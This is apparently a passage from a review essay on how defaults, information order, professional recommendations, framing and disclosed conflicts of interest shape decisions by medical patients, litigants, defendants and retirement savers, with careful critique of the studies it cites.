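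The first trial also mixed the effects of defaults and order, because the marked option always came first on the list. The standard form listed comfort first too, so order cannot explain why patients chose comfort less often on that form than on the one with comfort marked. But order could explain part of the difference between the standard form and the life-extension form.

### What patients did when they learned about the default

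In the first trial, an investigator telephoned patients after they had returned their forms to explain what a default was and how the other forms differed. The investigator then read out each patient's choices and asked whether the patient wanted to change anything. Two of the 95 patients decided to reconsider, but neither changed a choice about treatment. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent in another form. Two months later, satisfaction with the planning averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

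Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. The telephone call is weaker evidence for this than it seems because it also had a default. Patients who declined to change their choices kept the form they had already signed, while changing them meant more paperwork, and Pennsylvania law requires two witnesses or a notary for a directive. Sending everyone a blank form and asking them to choose again would have been a stricter test. The patients' high satisfaction doesn't settle the question either, because most had not yet received the care they had chosen.

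The second trial allows a rough estimate of how many patients the default could sway. Among patients who completed a form, 37.5% of those given the life-extension form chose comfort despite the mark, and 36.5% of those given the comfort form did not choose comfort. If nobody reacts against a default by choosing the opposite, about 74% would have given the same answer on either form, and about 26% would have followed the mark. That 26% is a large share for a decision of this kind, but it hardly suggests that patients in general have no settled views.

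Strong preferences can lead people to reject a default. The standard plan in the American government's drug insurance for older people had a deductible, which meant patients paid the first $250 of their drug costs each year. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues note that most people nevertheless chose plans without a deductible.

Defaults also influenced the Chinese patients with advanced cancer in *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), who chose comfort less often than the Pennsylvania patients on every form. Compared with a similar form with nothing selected, preselecting comfort raised the share choosing it from 16.3% to 32.6%, and preselecting life-extending care raised the share choosing that option from 37.2% to 66.0%.

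Thinking harder may not make patients rely less on a default. In the trial reported in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate expressed much the same preferences about life support as patients who had to answer on instinct. The trial did not test defaults, so it leaves open whether deliberation would help a patient who is given a form with an option already marked.

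### Different forms, similar care

The pre-marked options changed what patients wrote, but there is no sign that they changed patients' later care or outcomes. Halpern, Small and colleagues followed patients for a median of 18 months and counted the days they spent alive and out of hospital. The median was 554 days with the comfort form, 550 with the life-extension form and 486 with the standard form, and neither pre-marked form did worse than the standard one. The groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, admissions to hospital or intensive care, or the cost of inpatient care.

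One reason is that the forms would have changed the care of few people in the trial even if doctors had followed them exactly. Counting all patients, only 12 more in 100 chose comfort with the comfort form than with the life-extension form, and a directive applies only if the patient loses the ability to decide.

Doctors and families may also give less weight to forms with a default. In a conference poster, *Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden*, Cloughesy (2023) reports that preferences on a form with a default were, in some circumstances, more likely to be overridden than those on a standard form. This would be reasonable, since a mark the patient made herself is better evidence of her wishes than one already on the form. If a clinic uses defaults to steer patients towards comfort care, their directives may therefore carry less authority when they are needed.

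### Whether order is weaker than a default

The order of information has less consistent effects than defaults do. In all the advance directive experiments, people moved towards the default option. Reading the risks last made aspirin and tamoxifen less attractive, did not change the appeal of two operations, and made a medicine more attractive in the Australian experiment.

Where order does have an effect, it is harder to show that the effect is weaker than that of a default. The odds ratio for consenting to aspirin was 2.27. In the larger directive trial, the odds ratio for choosing comfort works out at about 1.8 between the comfort form and the standard form, and 2.9 between the two marked forms. The aspirin result falls between these, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 5. The results also come from different people making different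 decisions. A proper comparison would need to vary order and default separately for the same decision, and the directive trials varied them together.

The default results deserve more confidence because they come from documents with legal force. Nearly all the people who read about neck arteries in a waiting room were presumably there for something else, and no treatment depended on their answers. The tamoxifen trial lies in between, because the women were at high risk and could have asked their doctors for the drug, but the order effect appeared in their opinions of it.

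Even an advance directive is only partly a real decision. The document is valid, but the patient who signs it has to imagine what she would want if she became too ill to speak. A default may influence that kind of choice more than a decision about whether to have an operation next week.

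## Experiments on doctors' recommendations

Patients often have good reason to follow a doctor's recommendation, so researchers have mostly tested recommendations that carry no useful information or that favour the worse option, and counted how many people follow them.

In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers an online questionnaire with scenarios in which one treatment was obviously best for the patient's health. The doctor recommended that treatment in some scenarios, recommended against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest. The recommendations still significantly affected the volunteers' choices. In *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) write that the influence of recommendations may be strong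 enough to make patients choose a treatment that is less promising for them.

A volunteer who follows bad advice may be reasoning sensibly. Real doctors presumably seldom recommend an obviously worse treatment without a reason, so she may assume that the doctor in the scenario knows something she hasn't been told. An invented scenario has no further facts, so trusting the doctor leads her to choose the worse treatment, even though the same habit serves her well with her own doctor. How often this habit harms real patients depends on how often their doctors give such advice.

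### Advice against the patient's own preference

Mendel and colleagues (2012) tested how recommendations affect a preference-sensitive decision in 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis. Each patient said which of two drugs they preferred and was then told that a fictitious clinician recommended the other one. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the recommended drug. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who did not.

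The gap between the figures for the two diagnoses is a good reason not to quote either one for patients in general. Both may also be somewhat too high, because they were measured against each patient's first answer, and some people change their minds just because they are asked again.

In *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016) varied when patients received advice. Under models of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together, doctors should hold back their recommendation until the patient has formed a preference. In the experiment, 208 German inpatients with schizophrenia or a related illness, all nearly ready to go home, chose between two invented drugs. The drugs worked equally well but had different side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. One group received no advice. Another read the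 drug descriptions together with a note that their physician recommended drug A. A third group chose first, then read the same recommendation and chose again.

Without advice, 42% of patients chose drug A, compared with 51% of those who had the recommendation from the start and 71% of those who received it after making an initial choice. In this last group, 27 of the 47 patients who had first chosen drug B switched to A, and all 22 who had first chosen A kept it.

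Delaying the advice was supposed to protect patients' preferences, but it seems to have made the advice more powerful. The early advice may have had no effect, since its 9-point effect has a margin of error of about 17 points. Hamann and colleagues suggest that patients gave most weight to whatever they read last, or that advice carries more authority when it comes after the patient has stated a preference. The second explanation makes some sense, because a patient who says she wants drug B and then reads that her own doctor recommends A may suppose that he has considered her answer and disagrees. She would be mistaken, because everyone who received advice received the same advice. She may also take the request to choose again as a hint that her first answer was wrong. No group chose twice without advice, so the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

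The patients' preferences were probably weak. The researchers designed drug A so that only about 20% of patients would want it, and tested the descriptions on 15 people, yet 42% of the group without advice chose it. A patient with little preference between tiredness and a dry mouth loses little by letting her doctor decide. Patients who switched found the advice more helpful than those who kept to their choice did (5.7 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). They also tended to feel more limited in their freedom of choice, though that difference could be due to chance.

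A recommendation can also change what people think of the treatments. Meinhardt and colleagues asked 201 people, nearly all of them students in Tübingen, to imagine a torn knee ligament, an injury for which surgery and physiotherapy usually work about equally well. The participants read about both treatments and stated a preference, then listened to a recording of a doctor who explained the options and recommended one. Their preferences moved towards the recommended treatment, and they viewed it more favourably than before. The doctor's gender made no difference.

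The size of this shift may be exaggerated, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not remember which treatment the doctor had recommended. But the change in attitudes makes it harder to tell whether a doctor has overridden a patient's wishes. The usual check is to ask the patient afterwards whether she got the treatment she wanted, and she will say yes if the recommendation changed what she wanted.

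### Mild praise for one option

Doctors can also show a preference without openly recommending anything. In an online experiment for *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (2021), Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues showed 684 people a film of an actor playing a doctor who describes two treatments. The 324 viewers with cancer, kidney disease or a rheumatic disease watched a film about their own kind of illness. The others had none of these diseases.

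In half of the films, the doctor added that he had very good experiences with one treatment and that patients did very well on it. He also mentioned a practical advantage, for example that dialysis at the hospital means less hassle at home. Viewers of all the films then marked their preference on a scale from 0, for the treatment praised in those films, to 10, for the other one. The average was 5.3 without the praise and 4.7 with it.

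The effect was small. The praise accounted for about 1% of the variation in viewers' preferences, and the difference works out at about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than the 0.3 that the Cochrane reviewers of framing studies classed as small. Some of it may not be due to the doctor's opinion, because the films with praise also mentioned an advantage that the other films left out. But the doctor was a stranger on a screen, and patients may care more about the opinion of a specialist who has treated them for years. Pieterse and colleagues caution that experiments with filmed consultations are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size in practice.

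The praise did not detectably change how much say viewers expected to have in the decision, which averaged 5.0 with it and 5.1 without it on a scale from 1 to 7. A doctor who asks his patients whether they feel involved would therefore not find out that he had steered them slightly. Many patients might not mind, since 88% of all viewers said that a doctor's preference would influence them at least to some extent, and 81% said they would appreciate that.

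Pieterse and colleagues conclude that a doctor's preference steers patients regardless of how much influence the patients are aware of. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because they adjusted for how much influence viewers expected but did not report whether the praise worked as well on viewers who expected none as on those who expected a lot.

### What people know before they hear the advice

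A patient who already understands the benefits and harms has less to learn from a recommendation and may be harder to sway. Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer tested this in interviews with 897 German adults about screening for an unnamed cancer (*Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, 2017).

About half of the participants received information modelled on real leaflets about breast screening. It gave the benefit as a relative reduction in deaths, quoted five-year survival rates and left out the harms. Five-year survival is a misleading measure of what screening achieves. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, he survives three years, but if screening finds the tumour at 62, he counts as a five-year survivor even though he still dies at 70. The other participants received absolute numbers for both benefits and harms, including the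 risk of overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms).

Everyone then decided whether to be screened, and afterwards imagined their own doctor recommending for or against it. The doctor mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, without numbers, in words based on how German gynaecologists counsel women. Among those whose first choice conflicted with the recommendation, 33.1% of the 235 people with poor information switched to match it, compared with 16.0% of the 225 people with balanced numerical information.

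Better information thus halved the share who switched to the doctor's recommendation. Even with the poor leaflet, two thirds of those who disagreed with the doctor kept their original choice. Among all participants, including those who had agreed with the doctor from the start, the recommendation changed the choices of about 17 in 100 with poor information and 8 in 100 with balanced information. For comparison, having to pay 200 euros for the test reduced the share who initially wanted it by about 10 percentage points.

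Every recommendation in the experiment was one-sided, so the results don't establish that informed patients resist bad advice in particular. The better-informed participants might have resisted a doctor who went through the benefits and harms properly just as often, in which case the leaflet would have made them more stubborn but no better at judging advice. Wegwarth and colleagues also measured what people said they would do about screening, not whether they went.

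### When advice backfires

In the experiments described so far, recommendations moved people towards the recommended option or had no effect. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, found that an expert's recommendation can also push people away from the recommended option. They attribute this to reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Their participants were University of Pennsylvania students choosing among four granola bars.

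The students saw ratings of each bar's taste and its calories. Bar C was better than bar B on both, and bar A was better than bar D on both, so almost everyone chose A or C. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars. Recommendations from an ordinary shopper at a taste test made no clear difference. But 70.6% of students chose bar C when *Health and Fitness* magazine strongly recommended it, compared with 92.9% when the magazine strongly recommended against it.

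Those percentages come from groups of about 16 students, but a second experiment with 90 students also found a backlash among those who believed they might receive the bar they chose. In that group, 95.0% picked C after the magazine advised against it, compared with 65.2% after it recommended C. Among students who expected a randomly selected bar, advice against C reduced its share from 75.0% to 44.4%. People may therefore resist advice more when a decision feels like their own, so experiments in which patients make imaginary choices may underestimate this resistance.

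A third experiment, with 119 students, used a questionnaire to measure how strongly each person tends to resist being told what to do. Students with high scores chose bar C more often when the magazine advised against it (79.3%) than when the magazine recommended it (53.3%). Students with low scores chose it less often when the magazine advised against it (35.7%) than when the magazine recommended it (62.5%). Overall, about 58% chose bar C whichever advice they read, because the two effects cancelled out.

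This result may not carry over fully to medicine. The students hadn't asked for the magazine's opinion, and they could judge a granola bar from its taste and calories about as well as the magazine could. Patients usually go to a doctor for advice, and often can't judge the options without it. Fitzsimons and Lehmann mention research on a breast cancer prevention trial in which patients who said their doctor had advised them to enrol were 13 times as likely to take part as the others. These patients faced a real decision, but the doctors may have recommended the trial mainly to those who were suitable or already keen, so the advice probably does not account for the whole difference.

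### What doctors would choose for themselves

A patient who finds it hard to judge a doctor's recommendation can ask what the doctor would do in her place. The question is useful only if the answer gives her information that an ordinary recommendation does not.

Doctors seem to choose differently for themselves than they recommend for patients. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave American primary care doctors two hypothetical decisions. They asked some to choose as if they were the patient, and others to recommend a treatment to a patient.

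In one scenario, described in HuffPost's *Doctors May Suggest Different Treatments For Patients Than For Themselves*, doctors considered two operations for colon cancer, each of which would cure 80 of 100 patients without complications. With the first, 16 of the other patients would die within two years and 4 would be cured but have serious side effects, such as chronic diarrhoea. With the second, all 20 would die. Of the doctors choosing for themselves, 37.8% preferred the second operation, which had the higher death rate, but only 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. In the other scenario, about treatment for avian influenza, 62.9% of doctors choosing for themselves preferred the option with more deaths, and 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended it.

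The doctors' recommendations may have been better than their own choices, though the results are sometimes reported as evidence of a double standard. Anyone who prefers the second operation prefers a 4% chance of dying to a 4% chance of being cured with unpleasant side effects. Some people may hold that preference after careful thought, but others could hold it because they vividly imagine chronic diarrhoea. Ubel told WebMD that doctors find it easier to push such emotions aside when they are advising someone else. His explanation is plausible, but the results would be the same if doctors had recommended the operation with fewer deaths because it was easier to defend afterwards.

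Mendel and colleagues tested how the question "What would you do if you were me, doctor?" affected the recommendations of 515 psychiatrists at a German congress. Some read about a patient with depression, who could take an antidepressant or wait and see whether the symptoms improved. Others read about a patient with schizophrenia who sometimes forgot his medication, and who could take it by mouth or have long-acting injections. Each psychiatrist made an ordinary recommendation, answered a patient who asked the question, or imagined having the illness. The table shows the share of psychiatrists in each role who chose the more invasive treatment.

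| Treatment chosen | Ordinary recommendation | "What would you do if you were me?" | Choosing for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant | 79.3% | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Long-acting injection | 46.4% | 58.8% | 14.1% |

Answers to the question were no closer to what psychiatrists would choose for themselves than ordinary recommendations were, and if anything they were further away. Because different psychiatrists filled each role, the results can't show which of them gave an answer that differed from their own choice. But in the depression scenario, the gap between answers and personal choices implies that at least 42 in every 100 psychiatrists would have given such an answer.

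A psychiatrist can have sound reasons to recommend an antidepressant to a patient when he would wait himself. He may trust himself to notice if his depression gets worse, and doubt that a patient would come back in time. He may also fear being blamed if a patient he advised to wait attempts suicide, though that reason serves him more than the patient. The question "What would you do?" is also ambiguous, since it could mean "What would you do with my life and my values?" or "What would you do if you fell ill?" Still, a patient who hears "I'd take the antidepressant" will probably believe she has learned something about the doctor's own preference. If he would have waited, he has misled her, even if the antidepressant is right for her. He could avoid this by explaining why his advice to her differs from what he would do himself.

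### Deference to evidence or loss of control

A patient's reasons for following a recommendation partly determine whether she keeps control of the decision. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview research and similar studies, describes the reasons surgical patients gave for going along with their doctors. Some trusted the doctor to know best or felt they knew too little to question him. Others found it hard to refuse because they feared they would no longer be seen as "good" patients.

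Some patients follow a surgeon's recommendation because they trust his knowledge, and others because they want to seem cooperative. The first group uses his advice as evidence about which treatment is better, and could in principle stop following it if they learned that he was often wrong. The second group would agree to whatever he recommended. An experiment would count both as having followed the recommendation. Researchers could distinguish them by varying the quality of the advice in a way patients can detect, because only the first group should then follow good advice more often than bad.

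Even patients who defer to a doctor because of the doctor's expertise may be too trusting on some subjects. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a survey of 412 American primary care doctors in which 76% wrongly took better five-year survival among people whose cancer was found by screening as proof that the screening saves lives. They also cite a survey of 824 American doctors in which 92% said they ordered tests for legal rather than clinical reasons. A patient cannot easily tell whether a doctor is recommending a scan because of her cancer risk or to avoid being sued.

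People with medical knowledge appear to defer less to medical advice. According to Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow*, the average patient followed medical standards 54.4% of the time, people with a doctor in the family 50.6%, and doctors themselves even less. The largest gap was for antibiotics, where guidelines recommend starting with drugs that target few kinds of bacteria. Persson and Polyakova, the economists behind the analysis, think doctors depart from this advice because they know it is partly meant to slow the spread of resistant bacteria. If so, these doctors are acting on the knowledge that the advice protects other people as well as the patient, not on a belief that it is mistaken. Most patients may not have that knowledge when they follow it.

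Doctors also often recommend a treatment without asking what the patient wants. *Is There Less Shared Decision Making When the Provider Makes a Recommendation?* reports a survey of 440 breast cancer patients, 85% of whom said that their doctor had recommended a particular operation. Of the patients who received a recommendation, 45% said the doctor had asked for their preferences, compared with 66% of those who received none. The survey relied on patients' memories, and some doctors may have recommended an operation because the medical reasons for it were strong.

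## Experiments with legal and financial clients

When the stakes are money, researchers can calculate each option's average value, which they can rarely do for an operation. They can then offer people two options of equal average value and test whether the presentation affects which one they choose. As in the medical experiments, many participants were students, and most of the lawsuits were hypothetical.

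### The same lawsuit from each side

In an experiment Rachlinski published in 1996, law students considered a copyright dispute. Half played the plaintiff, who could accept a $200,000 settlement or go to trial, with a 50% chance of winning $400,000 and a 50% chance of winning nothing. The other half played the defendant, who could pay $200,000 to settle or go to trial, with a 50% chance of paying $400,000 and a 50% chance of paying nothing.

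In *Prospect Theory, Risk Preference, and the Law*, Guthrie (2003) recounts an experiment in which students played plaintiffs or defendants and chose between a $200,000 settlement and a trial with a 50% chance of a $400,000 award. Both options had the same average outcome, so students who cared only about the average should have been indifferent, and students who disliked risk should have settled in either role. But 77% of the plaintiffs preferred to settle, while 69% of the defendants preferred a trial. This fits prospect theory, according to which people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

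Guthrie notes that this is technically a reflection effect, although legal writers tend to call both reflection and framing effects "framing." Plaintiffs receive money and defendants pay it, so they face different outcomes, whereas a framing effect comes from different descriptions of the same outcome. The distinction matters for advice because rewording an option cannot change whether a client is the plaintiff or the defendant.

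A lawyer can choose what to compare a settlement offer with. Suppose a pirated edition has cost a publisher $400,000 in sales, and the pirate offers her $200,000. Her lawyer can say that settling would leave her $200,000 better off than she is today, or $200,000 worse off than she was before the piracy. If she knows what she lost, she can work out either statement from the other. The first makes the settlement look like a gain, which should incline her to take it. The second makes it look like a loss, and a trial then looks like her chance to get everything back.

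In Korobkin and Guthrie's *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* (1994), undergraduates judged settlement offers from the plaintiff's side. Wistrich and Rachlinski's *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation* (2013) reports that in all three framing experiments, students found an offer more attractive when it appeared as a gain than when an economically equivalent offer appeared as a loss. However, the two versions could differ in more than wording. In a scenario about a car accident, insurance had already covered part of some plaintiffs' losses, so the offer would leave them ahead, while other plaintiffs would still be out of pocket. Plaintiffs who are out of pocket may have reasons besides the wording to hold out for more.

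*Decision making in civil disputes* (2008) tested the effect of framing separately from the effect of being plaintiff or defendant. People were more willing to settle when the choice was framed positively, whichever side they played. So the lawyer's framing probably matters, though by less than the 46-point gap between Rachlinski's plaintiffs and defendants might suggest.

The pattern reverses when the plaintiff has a weak case. Guthrie gave law students a lawsuit in which the plaintiff had a 1% chance of winning $5,000 at trial or could settle for $50, so the two options were again worth the same on average. Of the plaintiffs, 62% preferred a trial, while 84% of the defendants preferred to settle. A defendant's willingness to take risks therefore depends on how likely he is to lose, and a lawyer who always assumed that defendants want to fight would often be wrong. But the sums were small,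 and some students may have thought it worth $50 to avoid court.

Some evidence also comes from real cases. Wistrich and Rachlinski cite an analysis of settlement decisions in which defendants as a group took more risk than the averages justified. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, compared rejected offers with the eventual results in about 2,000 California cases. In about 61% of cases, plaintiffs did no better at trial than the offer they had rejected, at an average cost of about $43,000. Defendants made the equivalent mistake in only 24% of cases, but at an average cost of about $1.1 million. One would expect this pattern if defendants gamble to avoid a certain loss. The data can't show whether wording affected the decisions, because nobody recorded how the lawyers had described the offers, and the cases that settled are missing.

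### What lawyers make of the same offers

A client who reacts to the frame might still decide well if her lawyer doesn't. In *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (1997), Guthrie and Korobkin found that lawyers reacted much less to the frame than college students did. They suggest that lawyers come closer than other people to judging offers by their expected value, and that this helps explain why so many lawsuits settle.

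Babcock and colleagues (1995) found that framing affected lawyers as strongly as it affected nonlawyers in a negotiation experiment, according to Wistrich and Rachlinski. Belton, Thomson and Dhami also found a significant framing effect among both lawyers and other professionals in *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement*.

Wistrich and Rachlinski put the question to 108 practising lawyers in the United States and Canada. Each lawyer represented one side in a copyright case in which the plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning $200,000, and each side would spend $50,000 on a trial. For the plaintiff, a trial was worth $50,000 on average ($100,000 less the expenses), and the defendant had offered $60,000. For the defendant, a trial would cost $150,000 on average, and the plaintiff had demanded $140,000. Either settlement was $10,000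 better than the average result of a trial. The table compares the lawyers' answers with those of the law students and of a group of federal magistrate judges who had considered the same case in an earlier experiment.

| Who judged the offer | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Favoured settling, plaintiff's side | Favoured settling, defendant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, ordinary case | 50% | 77% | 31% |
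| Law students, weak case | 1% | 38% | 84% |
| Practising lawyers | 50% | 43.9% | 23.5% |
| Federal magistrate judges | 50% | nearly 40% | 25% |

The gap between the two groups of lawyers is about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 17, so its size is uncertain. More experienced lawyers were no less affected. Most lawyers on both sides turned down an offer better than the average trial result, perhaps because they doubted that a "take it or leave it" offer was final.

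These results may conflict less than they seem to. A lawyer can ignore whether insurance has already covered part of a client's loss when he works out what the case is worth, because that is a fact about the client. It is harder for him to ignore which side he represents, because he has taken on the client's point of view along with the case. If so, a lawyer is more likely to correct reactions that come from the client's personal circumstances than those that come from being the one who pays.

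People who handle many cases at once may make better decisions. Guthrie and Rachlinski (2006), in *Insurers, Illusions of Judgment & Litigation*, found that insurers appear to decide more rationally than other participants in lawsuits, though they still make errors. An insurer with a thousand claims is right to focus on the average outcome because it can expect good and bad luck to even out, which a person with one lawsuit can't. A plaintiff who needs $200,000 to keep her business open has an excellent reason to prefer that sum to a gamble with the same average payout but an even chance of nothing, and a lawyer who told her the two were worth the same would be giving her bad advice.

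Guthrie and Korobkin draw a similar line. They conclude that lawyers' influence makes settlement more efficient when the client would otherwise commit a "cognitive error", but not when the client has different preferences or goals. In another of their scenarios, a landlord has left a tenant without heating for months. Students were more willing to accept his offer when a family emergency had called him abroad than when he had ignored the tenant's calls. He offered the same amount in both versions, but a tenant may reasonably want a court to say that the landlord behaved badly, and her lawyer should not talk her out of it by arguing that the offer is generous.

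A lawyer will often find it hard to tell whether a client's response to an offer reflects an error or a preference. He could describe the offer both as an improvement on her position today and as a shortfall from her position before the dispute, and ask why she would accept or refuse it. If her answer changes with the description, she probably needs help with the comparison. If she still refuses because she wants a public judgment, the decision is hers. Given the lawyers' own results, a lawyer who is sure that his client has misjudged an offer may have misjudged it himself.

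### Pleading guilty on a lawyer's advice

A defendant who considers a plea bargain compares a certain punishment with the risk of a worse one. Because researchers cannot prosecute volunteers, some study this choice by accusing students of cheating. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (2013), Dervan and Edkins had students solve logic problems, some of which they were supposed to solve alone. An accomplice posing as another participant asked half of the students for help with these, and most of them gave it. The experimenter then accused guilty and innocent students alike. They could admit to cheating and lose their payment for taking part, or go before an academic board that could impose heavier penalties.

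Among the guilty students, 89% accepted the deal, compared with 56% of the innocent ones. The students thought the accusation was real, which makes this stronger evidence than a vignette experiment, although the worst penalty they faced was much milder than prison. They also had nobody to advise them.

In *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas*, Henderson and Levett (2018) gave some accused students an advocate, whose role was roughly that of a defence lawyer. The advocate either recommended the deal, recommended a hearing or explained the options without taking sides. Innocent students admitted to cheating much more often when he recommended the deal than when he recommended a hearing. Guilty students were also less inclined to take the deal when he advised against it.

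The same deference has different consequences for innocent and guilty students. An innocent student who follows advice to take the deal confesses falsely, even though she knows better than any advocate that she is innocent. A guilty student who follows advice to refuse it may receive a heavier penalty. Following the advice can still be reasonable for either student, because an experienced advocate may well know better than the student how the board will see the evidence. An innocent defendant facing strong evidence may be right to take a deal, though that is a fault of the plea system more than of the advice.

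*Defense Attorney Plea Recommendations and Client Race* (Edkins, 2011) reports an experiment in which defence lawyers were given a case that varied only in the client's race. The lawyers recommended pleas with longer sentences to a Black client than to a white client. A client sees only his own lawyer's advice about his own case, so he cannot notice this difference when deciding how much weight to give the advice.

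Researchers have much less evidence on how the wording of a plea offer affects defendants. Suppose the likely sentence after a trial is eight years and the prosecutor offers three. A lawyer can describe the offer as three years in prison or as five years of freedom that a trial would put at risk. Both descriptions give the same information to a client who knows the two figures, but the settlement experiments suggest that the second would make the deal more attractive. Bibas argued in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (2004) that framing and attitudes to risk help explain why plea bargains do not simply follow the strength of the evidence.

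The defendant's situation may matter as much as the lawyer's words. A defendant who is free on bail will probably see any prison sentence as a loss. The same plea looks like a gain to someone who has already spent months in jail and would go home tomorrow by accepting it. Guthrie's experiment also suggests a particular danger for innocent people. Most defendants facing a weak lawsuit paid $50 to avoid a 1% chance of a large loss, and an innocent person with little evidence against her might accept a minor conviction for the same reason. However, people may not treat a criminal record like a $50 payment.

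### An annuity as income or as an investment

An annuity pays a person a regular income until she dies, in exchange for a sum of money. It protects her against outliving her savings, and economists have long wondered why so few people buy one. Brown, Kling, Mullainathan and Wrobel (2008) proposed in *Why Don't People Insure Late-Life Consumption?* that people think of annuities as investments, and that annuities look bad when viewed that way.

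In an online survey, Americans aged 50 and over read about two fictional men and said which had made the better choice. In the consumption version, the man with the annuity could spend $650 a month for as long as he lived. In the investment version, he had put $100,000 into an account that earned $650 a month for life and would be worth nothing when he died. When the other man had a savings account, 72% of respondents preferred the annuity in the consumption version, compared with 21% in the investment version.

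This 51-point gap is much larger than most framing effects in medicine. This may be partly because few people have a settled opinion about annuities. The descriptions also lead people to make different calculations. Someone who put $100,000 into savings at 4% interest and took out $650 a month would run out of money after about 18 years. A 65-year-old has a strong reason to prefer the annuity if she thinks about what she will live on at 90, and the savings account if she thinks about what her children would get if she died at 70.

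The two versions were not fully equivalent, since only the investment version drew attention to the sum paid in and its lack of value at death. In *Framing Lifetime Income* (2013), the same four researchers found that mentioning the purchase price in the consumption version made no difference. That removes one explanation, though the investment version still put more stress on what the buyer's heirs would lose. In *What Makes Annuitization More Appealing?* (2014), Beshears and colleagues, again using hypothetical choices, also found that presentations stressing investment, flexibility and control made people less willing to turn their savings into an annuity.

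A related experiment concerned when to claim Social Security, a decision nearly every American worker has to make. People can start drawing the pension in their early sixties or wait for larger monthly payments. A common way to explain the choice is to calculate the break-even age, which is how long someone must live before waiting pays off. Brown, Kapteyn and Mitchell (2016), in *Framing and Claiming*, found that this explanation encouraged people to plan on claiming early, whereas presenting a later start as a gain encouraged them to wait. Government staff had used the break-even explanation for years. It is accurate and sounds neutral, but it draws attention to the risk of dying too soon and away from the risk of living for a long time on a small pension.

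None of this shows whether a particular client should buy an annuity, because she may care a great deal about leaving money to her children. A careful adviser would describe both what she could spend each month and what would remain when she died. But an adviser who earns a commission on annuities has a reason to talk about monthly income, and one who earns a percentage of the savings he manages has a reason to talk about investments. Audit visits provide evidence on what advisers with such incentives recommend, and laboratory experiments have tested whether telling clients about the incentives helps.

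### Telling clients about a conflict of interest

Disclosure is a popular remedy because it leaves everyone free to act. The adviser may keep his commission, and the client, who now knows about it, can trust the advice less. This works only if the client discounts the advice by about the right amount and the adviser does not respond to disclosure by giving worse advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found problems in both respects in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, had a better look and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest, and only some of the estimators they advised knew about it.

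Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested an average of about $16.50 per jar. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. The estimators discounted advice more heavily when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less with disclosure while the advisers earned more.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to mark their figures down. They may also have felt that the warning to estimators made it fair to push harder. Both explanations depend on the advisers knowing that the estimators had been warned. Estimators who learned that an adviser gained from a high figure could infer that his advice might be too high, but they had no good way to judge how much to discount it.

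Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better. An adviser recommended the worse one, and stood to gain if they chose it. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it. Turning him down now meant implying that he was dishonest and denying him a reward he had more or less asked for.

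This pressure came from the social situation. Sah and colleagues found that people felt freer to refuse when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. So a client who reads about commissions at home in a letter from a regulator can refuse more easily than one who hears about them in person from a friendly adviser. The pressure should also be weaker for a "Sponsored" label in a chatbot, because the customer doesn't have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings.

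Disclosure had better results in later experiments. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest, but many professionals can refuse a commission or a gift. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice, with real money at stake. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could tell clients they had none. A disclosure requirement can therefore protect even clients who never read the disclosure, by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts.

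The effect of disclosure also depends on how advisers see their job. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers to put clients first, as medicine tends to do. It could make advice more biased in settings where people expect advisers to look after themselves. The students with the coin jars had no professional duty to anyone, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a conscientious solicitor would act, though it may be a fair guide to how a salesman on commission would.

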